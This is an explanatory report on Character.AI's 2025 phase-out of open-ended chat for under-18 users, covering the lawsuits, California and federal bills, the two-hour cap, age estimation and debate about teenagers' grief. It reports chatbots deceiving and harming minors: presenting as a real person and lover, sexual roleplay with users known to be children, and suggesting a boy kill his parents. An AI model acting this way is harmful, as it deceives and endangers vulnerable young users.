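# Character.AI's Daily Chat Limits for Under-18 Users, October to November 2025

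## Why did Character.AI decide to end open-ended chat for teenagers?

Character.AI is an online service where people talk with AI characters. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, meaning back-and-forth conversation with no fixed plot or end point, by 25 November. Until then, it limited how long they could chat each day, starting at two hours. The decision followed a year of lawsuits by parents, some over the deaths of children, and several months of growing attention from regulators and lawmakers.

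### The service and its teenage users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in California in 2021. A Character is a chatbot persona, usually made by a user, that others can talk to. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) describes Characters ranging from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities such as Elon Musk. According to eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, the service was marketed as "AI that feels alive", and many people used Characters as companion chatbots, for friendship, romance or emotional support. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders, which is partly why Google is a defendant in the lawsuits below. Karandeep Anand became chief executive in 2025.

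Character.AI's minimum age was 13. By October 2025 the service had about 20 million monthly users, and under 10% of them, or fewer than two million, said they were under 18. The real number was presumably higher, since the service had largely relied on users to report their own age.

Teenagers who gave their true age already had a more restricted product. In October 2024, on the same day as the first lawsuit, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In December it announced a separate under-18 model with stricter limits on what Characters could say. The service also notified users when they had spent an hour on it. From March 2025, parents could get a weekly report showing how long their child had chatted and with which Characters, but not the conversations themselves. Under these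 measures, teenagers could still talk to Characters for as long as they liked.

### The first lawsuits

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida in October 2024. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024, according to Legal Newsline, which cites the lawsuit, after months of talking with Characters that imitated figures from *Game of Thrones*. Press accounts that put his death in 2023 are wrong. Garcia alleged that the conversations were sexually explicit, that the program falsely presented itself as a real person and even a lover, and that her son's mental health declined severely soon after he started using it. The ABA Journal's *Generative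 artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes an exchange in the complaint in which the chatbot asked him whether he was considering suicide after he had spoken of suicidal thoughts.

She sued the company, its founders and Google for wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices. Product liability was the broadest claim, because a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective design even if it took reasonable care. But the claim requires a product, and the company argued that Garcia was actually suing over speech. It cited earlier cases in which families blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. Courthouse News quotes its motion to dismiss: "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims."

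Judge Anne Conway ruled on that motion on 21 May 2025 and let most of the case go ahead. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech, but accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive it. She treated Character.AI as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism notes, but kept Google and both founders in the case.

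A ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death. FIRE, a group that litigates for free expression, complains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave the constitutional question only "a cursory analysis", and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology was less troubled. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, she called the ruling a "punt" that left the question open and so at least did not put chatbot output outside constitutional protection.

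Either way, the company now had to defend the design of its app. Under the distinction Conway drew, the strongest claims were about how the app worked rather than what any one Character had said.

Two Texas families, with children aged 17 and 11, sued in December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. According to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025), they alleged that both children had been psychologically abused, and that a chatbot had told one of them to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. The families also brought product liability and negligence claims, and asked the court to take the service offline until the company had fixed the alleged defects. The company's defence in this case was procedural. The older boy's mother later told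 a Senate subcommittee that the company had pushed the case towards arbitration, a private process without a jury, on the ground that her son had accepted its terms of use at 15.

### August to October 2025

On 25 August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies about chatbots having sexual and otherwise harmful conversations with children. Reuters had just reported on internal guidelines at Meta that allowed "romantic or sensual" exchanges with minors. The attorneys general warned that they would use their existing powers, mainly under consumer protection law, against companies that knowingly harmed children, but their letter imposed no duties or deadlines.

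Child-safety groups had meanwhile been testing the service. Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, concluded in April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots, including Character.AI's. In September, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative published a test in which adults using accounts registered to children logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, about one every five minutes. The testers chose the Characters and steered the conversations, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary teenager would have had such interactions. The test is still evidence that the protections introduced the previous winter had not solved the content problem.

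Next, on 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, announced orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It issued them under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it compel companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of anything. The agency wanted to learn, among other things, how the companies evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). According to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, the orders were dated 10 September and gave each company 45 days from service to answer. A company served that day would have had until 25 October, four days before Character.AI's announcement.

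Three more families sued on 15 and 16 September, two in the federal court in Colorado and one in New York. Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, whose daughter Juliana died by suicide on 8 November 2023, aged 13, brought the first case. The other two suits concerned "Nina", 15, from New York state, and "T.S.", 13, from Colorado, both of whom survived. *Google And AI Co. Sued Over Teen Death, Sexual Content* (Dupont, 2025) reports that the three complaints together alleged a suicide, a suicide attempt and exposure to sexually explicit material.

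Juliana's parents alleged that Characters had sexually abused her through psychological manipulation. Her mother told CBS News that confiding in the chatbot about suicide was like telling the wall, because "there was nobody there to help." The families' lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), also accused Google of misleading parents with a fraudulent app store rating that presented Character.AI as safe for users aged 13 and over.

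The plaintiffs again claimed strict liability and negligence, and Mealey's *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots’ Harm To Minors* (2025) counted six known suits over harm to minors. Publicly, the company expressed sympathy for the families and said that it worked with teen safety experts and invested "tremendous resources" in its safety programme, according to IBTimes UK's *'You're Mine to Do Whatever I Want'*. It had not yet had to answer these complaints in detail when it announced the ban six weeks later.

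Garcia testified to the Senate on 16 September. In her written statement (Garcia, 2025), she objects to much more than explicit content, including the chatbots' memory, which she says "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

California then became the first state to put companion chatbots under a detailed law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors altogether. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires every operator to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services, and to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. For users whom the operator *knows* to be minors, it must also

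- tell them that they are talking to an AI,
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against chatbots telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

None of this required Character.AI to stop teenagers from chatting. Under SB 243, a 13-year-old could talk to a Character all day, with a reminder every three hours. But the law increased the legal risk of keeping teenage users, because each violation could now lead to a lawsuit. An operator that started estimating its users' ages would also know of many more minors than before.

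SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's provisions for minors with much more specific ones, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

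Operators will have to determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) will by default limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. A complete ban on minors is the simpler way to comply, because the operator then avoids nearly all of these requirements and only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. California now permits, with conditions, roughly the arrangement that Character.AI used in the first days of its transition and then abandoned.

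Also in October 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported on a Character called "Bestie Epstein", which imitated the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It had logged more than 3,000 conversations, and it kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. The company removed it and several others the Bureau had flagged. Nolan also lists earlier cases, including Characters that impersonated Sewell Setzer and two British teenagers who had died, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. These were all failures of moderation on a service where users could make new Characters faster than journalists could find them.

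On 28 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors, or encourage them to harm themselves or commit violence, would face criminal penalties, with a maximum of $100,000 per offence according to K-12 Dive. Of all the official steps, this bill came closest to requiring what Character.AI announced the next day.

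The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May, but the full Senate has not voted on it. Civil liberties groups object that its language is too broad, as The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports. In August 2026, a Senate committee advanced four other child-safety measures that cover chatbots among other things, setting up a conflict with a package the House had already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

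### The company's reason, and the alternatives

In its announcement, the company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about the content teenagers might encounter and about how open-ended chat in general might affect them, "even when content controls work perfectly". Acknowledging the second concern was a much larger concession, because the content filters the company had spent a year building could not remove any risk that came from the format itself. A lonely 14-year-old may come to depend on a Character that is always available, even if it never says anything sexual or cruel.

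The change fits this reason well. Teenagers lost open-ended chat but could still use the Characters in videos, stories and streams, which suggests that the company was worried about more than what its Characters said. Anand made a similar point to the New York Times, in an interview that eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* also quotes. He said that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment".

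But the company presented the worry as a question others had raised, and did not say it had found any such effect in its own users. Anand also denied that specific safety concerns had driven the decision. The two statements are compatible, since a company can act on a general doubt about a format without having any particular harm in mind. A defendant in six lawsuits could also be expected to make such a denial. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective, but a chief executive's admission that he had known of a specific danger would have much less protection.

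The competing explanation is that the company wanted to reduce its legal exposure. Bloomberg Government described the decision as a response to "growing pressure from lawmakers and a raft of lawsuits", and the company had listed regulators' questions among its reasons. Based on the ages users declared, the ban affected less than a tenth of them, but nearly all the known legal risk came from that group. Ending chat for them could not affect the claims already in court, which concerned events in 2023 and 2024, but it would limit the number of new ones.

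These explanations are hard to separate because the lawsuits also attacked the format, so concern about liability and concern for teenagers could have led to the same change. After Conway's ruling, the company was most likely to lose over the app's design. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who represents several of the families, told Nolan that the harm lay in "underlying design features" that foster emotional dependence in adults as well as children.

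The dates offer a little evidence about why the company acted. The GUARD Act is very unlikely to have prompted the decision, because the company could not have planned a four-week withdrawal, with a new age-checking system and replacement features, overnight. The bill may have affected the day of the announcement, and the company could have anticipated a similar bill after the September hearing, which Hawley chaired. The company's earlier record is more informative. It announced its first protections for teenagers on the day Garcia sued, and its under-18 model in the same week as the Texas suit. This timing suggests that the lawsuits prompted both changes, although the company may already have been preparing them.

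That the October announcement came soon after any single event is much weaker evidence of why the company acted. From late August 2025, a letter, an order, a lawsuit or a bill arrived every few weeks, so any announcement that autumn would have come soon after one of them. Internal records showing when work on the ban began and who asked for it would be far better evidence.

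## How did the daily limits work?

The two-hour daily cap took effect on the day of the announcement for every account registered to someone under 18. The company said it would lower the cap over the following weeks and remove open-ended chat "no later than November 25", according to Mashable's *Character.AI* (2025). Until then, teenagers kept talking to the under-18 model.

### What teenagers kept, and what the company promised

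The cap applied only to chat. According to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams, reread old conversations, and create Characters after the cutoff. However, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that minors would no longer be able to create chatbots.

Anand told The Verge that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on the remaining features than on chat. He wanted to turn the service from an AI companion into a "role-playing platform" where, according to TechCrunch, teenagers would use prompts to build stories or generate images. Old chats could supply material for short audio and video stories, and Anand told Mashable that violent or sexual passages the filters had missed would not carry over into them. The company also planned to explore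 games. Jain, the lawyer for several of the families, complained that the company had not explained what these other kinds of entertainment would involve, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

The other promise was an independent non-profit called the AI Safety Lab, which would develop safety techniques for AI entertainment. Character.AI would fund it, at least at first, and staff it with its own employees. Anand told The Verge that he wanted "an industry partnership, not a Character entity", and that outside partners would be named within weeks or months. Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots* reported that the company had already founded the lab and hoped other companies and academics would share research through it.

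It is unclear whether the lab ever did any work. Several reports on the November cutoff don't mention it, but they were mostly about the new features, so there was little reason to mention it. The lab had one funder, was staffed by that funder's employees and had no named partners, so it was not yet independent in any useful sense.

### From two hours to zero

Character.AI does not appear to have published the steps between two hours and zero. Its announcement, quoted by Government Technology, said only that the limit would "ramp down" before 25 November. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, described a Reddit user's screenshot of the pop-up about the two-hour limit but gave no figures for later limits. On 14 November, a company spokesperson told KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that the company had limited daily hours and announced the change widely so that users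 "would have time to adjust", but she gave no number. At the end of the month, Mashable's *Character.AI debuts choose-your-own-adventure Stories for teens amid ongoing scrutiny* (2025) still mentioned only the two-hour limit.

The cap may have fallen a little every day or in a few large steps, or it may have barely changed before the cutoff.

The only hints of a lower figure come from user complaints in RoboRhythms' *Character AI Break Timers Keep Interrupting Chats*. One user reported that a timer had ended the chat after 38 minutes, and another after roughly 30. Users also reported lockouts of 18 to 22 hours, which would fit an allowance that renewed once a day. A cap well below two hours would explain these complaints, but so would a faulty timer, and some users suspected that the timer kept counting while the app was idle or closed. The post is undated, many of the complaints came from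 adults whom the system treated as minors, and the blog promotes a rival service, so the post is not enough to reconstruct a schedule from.

### Whom a falling cap weans

Some arithmetic still helps to show whom such a cap affects, and when. The following is an illustration, not the company's schedule.

From 29 October to 24 November is 27 days. At a constant two hours a day, a teenager could have chatted for at most 54 hours in that time. Suppose instead that the company lowered the cap by the same amount each day, a little under four and a half minutes, so that it reached zero on 25 November. The maximum would then have been 28 hours. Three teenagers with different habits would have fared as follows:

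| Usual chat per day | First day below usual | Usual total over 27 days | Total under the falling cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 29 October | 135 hours | 28 hours |
| 2 hours | 30 October | 54 hours | 28 hours |
| 40 minutes | 17 November | 18 hours | about 15 hours |

A teenager who chats for five hours a day loses three hours, or 60%, on the first day, and then less than five more minutes each day. One who chats for 40 minutes a day is unaffected for 19 days, then loses all of that time in just over a week. Only a teenager who chats for two hours a day has their time reduced gradually over the whole period. A different schedule would change most of these figures, but the five-hour user would still lose 60% on the first day if the limit started at two hours.

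A falling cap therefore works best for gradually reducing moderate users' time. For the heaviest users, who seem most likely to depend on a Character, most of the reduction came at once and without warning. The company could have spread the loss more evenly by limiting each account to a shrinking share of its recent use. But allowing some children four hours a day with a chatbot would have been hard to explain in court while the company was defending lawsuits about that kind of use.

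It is unclear how many teenagers were in each group, but some were heavy users. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, reports Anand's explanation that the company felt compelled to step in because it saw teenagers using bots for hours at a time or veering towards restricted topics. This explanation fits poorly with his denial in October that specific safety concerns lay behind the decision.

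### The cutoff on 24 and 25 November

TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that the company began removing chat on 24 November, a day before its deadline, starting in the United States and then moving to other countries. If so, the cap lasted 26 days for the first American users to lose chat, and the totals above are slightly too high for them. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* (Silberling, 2025) reports that underage users could no longer chat with Characters by 25 November.

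These accounts conflict only over teenagers outside the United States, and TechRadar's version fits the other evidence better. On 29 November, Newser was still writing that the company had "started cutting off access". The complaints on RoboRhythms also include one from a user in Sweden who still had a timer when many users thought the ban on minors was over. A timer makes sense only if the user could still chat. American teenagers probably lost chat on 24 or 25 November, and at least some others lost it later.

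The claim that some heavy users got extra time has much less support. Particle's *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided 'Stories' Experience*, a news app's summary, mentions "brief grace periods for select power users" without saying who qualified or how long the periods lasted. None of the fuller reports on the cutoff mentions such an exception. The phrase may be a garbled description of the staggered removal, and it would be unwise to rely on it.

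Character.AI gave users time to download their chat histories. It had consulted teenagers through ConnectSafely, a non-profit, about how to announce the change without condescension. The app displayed the message "A new chapter begins" when the cutoff took effect, according to Newser.

### How the company decided who was under 18

The limits could work only if the service could identify minors, and self-reported ages were a weak way to do that. Internet Matters, which publishes online-safety guides for parents, notes that anyone could open an account by giving an age between 13 and 17, with no check. Users could not change their age later or open a second account with a different age, but these restrictions did not catch people who had lied when they first signed up.

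The new age assurance system added several stages, and most users would meet only the first:

1. A model built by the company estimates the age of every user, new or existing. It looks at the kinds of Characters they choose, their conversations and other activity, their login details, and information from outside, such as linked social media accounts. A verified adult account on another platform counts as evidence that the user is an adult.
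2. If the model classes the user as an adult, nothing happens. If it classes them as a minor, the account moves to the under-18 version straight away.
3. A user who disputes this can send a selfie to Persona, an outside company that checks ages and identities for other platforms too, including Reddit. Software then estimates the person's age from their face.
4. If the selfie doesn't settle the matter, Persona asks for a government identity document.

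Persona's guide *Verifying Age* recommends this order to clients in general. It advises them to start with methods that need little from the user and to require documents "only when necessary", because no single technology is accurate for everyone.

The age assurance system arrived more slowly than the cap. Mashable reported in October that it would take a month to take effect, and Anand wrote on Reddit that it would start in the United States and reach other countries over the next few months. On 25 November, when chat for minors was due to end everywhere, PiunikaWeb (2025) found from a company support document that the checks still existed only in the United States. For much of the phase-out, the cap must have relied mainly on the ages users stated. A 14-year-old who had registered as an adult could probably keep chatting without the cap until the system checked their account, which outside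 the United States would be some time after the official end of teen chat.

### Flagged adults and missed minors

Any model that estimates whether a user is a minor will misclassify some adults as minors and some minors as adults. The company can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If it requires less evidence to flag a user as a minor, the model will identify more minors but also wrongly flag more adults.

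Because most users are adults, even a fairly accurate model would wrongly flag many of them as minors. Suppose, for illustration, that two million of the service's 20 million monthly users are minors, and that the model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It would flag 1.8 million minors and miss 200,000. It would also flag 900,000 adults, so one in three flagged users would be an adult. The real figures could be much better or worse. Anand told The Verge that the company could not know the "real numbers" of minors until the model was running, and that the goal was better accuracy, not 100%.

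PiunikaWeb reported that the system had flagged some adults as minors and given them no way to verify their age with a document, and that the company told them to file a support ticket. Anand said the company was working with Google to reduce such errors by using the age checks already built into Google accounts. Problems seem to have continued for some users even after they could reach Persona. RoboRhythms' troubleshooting guide *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out* describes accounts stuck in view-only mode for days after failed selfies, and advises users whose documents are awaiting manual review to expect a wait of 3 to 14 days.

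An adult whom the model flags as a minor can appeal through Persona. Only flagged users go there, so the selfie and document checks can catch a flagged minor who tries to pass as an adult, but not a minor whom the model already takes for an adult. Even for flagged minors, *Character.AI is banning minors from interacting with its chatbots* points out that face scans can't always tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Asking for a document when the scan is uncertain should catch many of those cases, but it also means asking many real 18-year-olds for documents. Anand told The Verge that "the answer is always yes" when asked whether someone could always get around such checks.

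### Privacy, and the critics' doubts

Responding to privacy concerns, Character.AI said that it would never see anyone's identity document, that Persona would delete documents after a week, and that most users would not have to submit anything new, according to PiunikaWeb. This reasonably addresses the fear of a leaked passport. It does less for users who object to profiling, because the company avoids asking most people for documents by analysing what everyone, including adults, does on the service.

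The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* warns that age assurance laws could give smaller AI firms another store of data useful for targeting advertisements. Character.AI's terms let it share user data with "vendors, affiliates, advertising partners" without saying exactly who they are. The centre does not show that Character.AI used age data in this way. But the promises about Persona cover the documents, whereas an estimate that a user is 15 is separate data produced by Character.AI's own model.

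The families' side doubted that the checks would work. Garcia called the company's plan for age verification "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved", and Jain said that the announcement was a good first step but lacked detail, Bloomberg Government reported on 30 October. That day and the next, Anand and a member of staff explained on Reddit the order of the checks, how long Persona would keep documents and where the rollout would start. As PiunikaWeb reports the posts, they did not say how often the model was wrong, which is what an outsider would most need to know to judge it. The company had a good reason to be vague about the model's signals, because teenagers who knew which Characters marked them as minors could avoid those Characters, but publishing error rates would not have helped them do this.

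## Did outsiders think the phase-out was the right way to do it?

Most outsiders who commented were glad that teenagers would lose open-ended chat, but they were much less happy with how the company took it away. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, thought that no 14-year-old should be talking to a Character, but also that four weeks of shrinking limits was an unsafe way to stop it.

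### Should teenagers have lost open-ended chat?

Some of the warmest praise came from Matthew Bergman, founder of the law centre that represents several of the families suing Character.AI. He told Bloomberg Government that this was "the only time in 30 years of litigation" he had seen a company take responsibility in this way. He hoped other chatbot developers would do the same, but said they still had to answer for what they had already done. His praise also suits his cases, since taking responsibility presumably implies some fault.

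Child-safety groups were pleased but wary. Common Sense Media had called for such an age limit in April. In *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform*, ParentsTogether calls the decision an important recognition of the risks but warns parents that children could still lie about their age.

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, liked the decision for a different reason. Kathleen Farley, its vice president of litigation, compared it to the film and video-game industries rating their own products by age. She argued that a company that chooses its audience is doing what the First Amendment encourages. Her comparison suggests that legislators can leave the matter to the industry. A rating board can watch a film before children do, but a conversation with a Character doesn't exist until the user has it, so an age limit has to cover the whole format. Farley also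 expected other companies to follow because of government probes and public outcry over the lawsuits, which suggests that the self-regulation is not entirely voluntary.

Megan Garcia was not reassured, having already called the age-verification plan meaningless without more detail. The Senate Judiciary Committee evidently did not think one company's policy was enough either, since it approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors by law, after Character.AI's own ban had taken effect.

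Meetali Jain, the lawyer for several families, objected that the ban did not change the product itself. She told Bloomberg Government that it "doesn't change any of the incentives" behind the design, and that the next wave of lawsuits would probably concern adults. She also thought the company should have had an age limit from the start. In *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, Harrison Dupré quotes her as saying that the industry's habit is to "move fast, launch a product globally, break minds", and then make minimal changes. The article also notes that Anand, the chief executive, told Wired in August 2025 that his six-year-old daughter loved the app, and that its disclaimers would keep users from mistaking a Character for a real companion.

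Jain is right about what the ban left unchanged, but her objection is a reason to do more for adults, not to let teenagers keep chatting.

The objections to the ban itself came mainly from young users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. Some of these users accepted sensible limits and filters against sexual material but objected to losing everything else. One wrote that, as a minor, they could no longer use an app that had helped them manage their mental health. Some of these complaints may be about services other than Character.AI.

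The study shows more clearly what its Character.AI users valued. One practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns with a Character because it was less awkward than with a person. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts by teenagers and parents, found that the benefits teenagers mentioned most often were emotional support and companionship. One user wrote stories and shared them with Character.AI for feedback.

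The same two studies also contain evidence for the ban. One teenager described a peer who let Character.AI make daily decisions, and another user said that a chatbot had continued a sexual roleplay after they told it they were underage. Some teenagers did benefit, but the case for keeping the format open to 13-year-olds is weak when a service can't reliably separate the benefits from the harms. Teenagers can also find writing feedback elsewhere more easily than they can find another confidant.

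### The argument for a slower ending

Halpern and other critics of the phase-out relied on an argument from attachment, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some teenagers are strongly attached to their Characters.
2. Losing such an attachment suddenly can cause grief, and in a few cases a crisis.
3. A gradual ending, with support, does less harm than a sudden one.
4. The harm it avoids is greater than the harm of letting teenagers chat for longer.
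5. So the company should have removed chat gradually and with support.

Halpern argued mainly from the first two steps. She told KQED that children might feel "like their best friend just died", that some suicidal behaviour had been associated with abrupt loss, and that parents should watch for emotional changes in the weeks after the cutoff. KQED connected this fear with Garcia's son, who became despondent after his mother took away his phone as punishment. Garcia later interpreted his state as a mix of withdrawal and grief. Her interpretation can't establish what caused his death, but it explains why Halpern took the risk seriously.

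She asked the California Department of Public Health to issue a public service announcement for parents. The department did not answer KQED's questions about whether it would.

Robbie Torney, a senior director at Common Sense Media, thought the time limits were better than going "cold turkey" but that weaning teenagers off more gradually would be safer. He also wanted the company to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians or telehealth appointments, and to teach parents how to recognise dependence and talk about it. "Character.AI built this problem and now they're pulling the plug," he said. Jain told Nolan on the day of the announcement that the company had not addressed the possible psychological impact of suddenly disabling access.

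Character.AI replied that it had consulted experts in teen online safety and given teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources. It had also announced the change in the app, on its website and blog, in its help centre, and on Reddit and Discord.

This answers the criticism that the ending came without warning, but not Torney's main complaint. He wanted the company to approach teenagers who weren't willing to look for help, and a list of resources helps those who are. The notices also appeared mostly where users would see them. Torney pointed out that many parents did not know their children used chatbots at all. The adults Halpern wanted to keep watch were therefore the least likely to hear about the cutoff.

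### How attached were teenagers?

KQED reports that in Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers, nearly three in four had used an AI chatbot, about half used one regularly, and a third said they preferred talking to a chatbot over talking to a person. These figures are not specific to Character.AI, and teenagers who prefer talking to a chatbot are not necessarily attached to one.

The best evidence on Character.AI itself comes from another study by the same Drexel University group, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected posts from the Character.AI forum on Reddit between January 2023 and April 2025. They searched for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", used a language model to find posts by teenagers, and checked the results by hand. This left 318 posts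 by users who gave their age as 13 to 17.

In 43 of the posts (13.5%), the writer described a strong bond with a Character. In 60 (18.9%), writers were frustrated that they couldn't cut down, and 15 described quitting and then going back. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Others grieved when the company removed Characters they had grown close to. One of them wrote that "it still hurts", despite knowing the dependence was unhealthy.

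So strong attachments certainly existed, but the study can't show how common they were. The researchers searched for posts about dependence, and teenagers who lost interest quickly had no reason to write one. As a purely hypothetical illustration, even if only 1% of the service's self-declared minors were this attached, that could be as many as 20,000 teenagers.

### What losing a companion chatbot does to people

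Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, put open-ended questions to 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app, in the days before and after it shut down in 2023. Most described a complex loss, often as a metaphorical or literal death, and most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate on another platform. According to the Syracuse University iSchool, a few people were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught, and Banks warned that people whose loss nobody recognises may go through "deep grief with no support". Soulmate's users had about a week's notice, but that did not prevent grief.

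A larger study, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), looked at Replika, a companion app that removed erotic roleplay in February 2023 without warning users. It compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% of the total (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad, and 60 of them linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika.

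Because people choose whether to post, De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, out of 100. The average was 8 if the update left the companion unchanged, 51 if it made the companion cold and uninterested, and 39 if it did so but the company let users go back to the old version. This supports a causal link between such a change and the mourning people expect to feel, but the experiment didn't measure what they would actually feel.

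These findings apply only partly to teenagers on Character.AI. The Replika users studied were adults, averaging 51 years old in one survey, and many were paying subscribers who regarded their Replika as a partner. They were probably more committed than a typical teenager with a free account. Replika also gave no warning, and its companions stayed on the app but rebuffed their users, which must have felt more like rejection than a closure date does. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that a Replika user talks to one companion, while a Character.AI user can talk to any number of Characters. Losing one Character might matter less, but the cutoff ended conversations with all of them at once.

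On the other hand, teenagers are still developing emotionally, and some had turned to Characters because they had nobody else to confide in. The adult percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many teenagers would suffer. But the adult studies show that people can grieve for a chatbot even when they know it is software, and the posts about deleted Characters show the same in teenagers.

### Do warning and support help?

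*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions on which a platform changed or ended people's relationships with a chatbot, including Character.AI's under-18 restrictions. For 19 of the 30, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They used software to label each post or comment for signs of anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and so on. They then compared the daily rates of these signs after each event with the trend before it, using three unrelated forums to adjust for other events at the time.

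After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, although the second estimate is also compatible with no change. The odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% when a platform had removed something that users relied on to keep the relationship going, compared with events that left such things in place. Removing open-ended chat seems a clear example of such a removal.

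The results on practical help support Torney's view. Where platforms had offered none, the immediate rise in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger than where they had offered some. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 7% to 108%, because the comparison included so few events. When platforms gave poor notice, the immediate reaction was not clearly different, but signs of depression grew faster over the following two weeks. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and others in which warning people before ending an immersive AI conversation reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached.

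By these standards Character.AI did fairly well. It gave four weeks' notice of the cutoff, let users download their chats and listed mental health resources. Do and colleagues count the last two as support, but they record only whether support was present, so a list of links counts as much as an appointment with a clinician. Their results suggest that some support is better than none, but they don't show whether Torney's version would have worked better than the company's.

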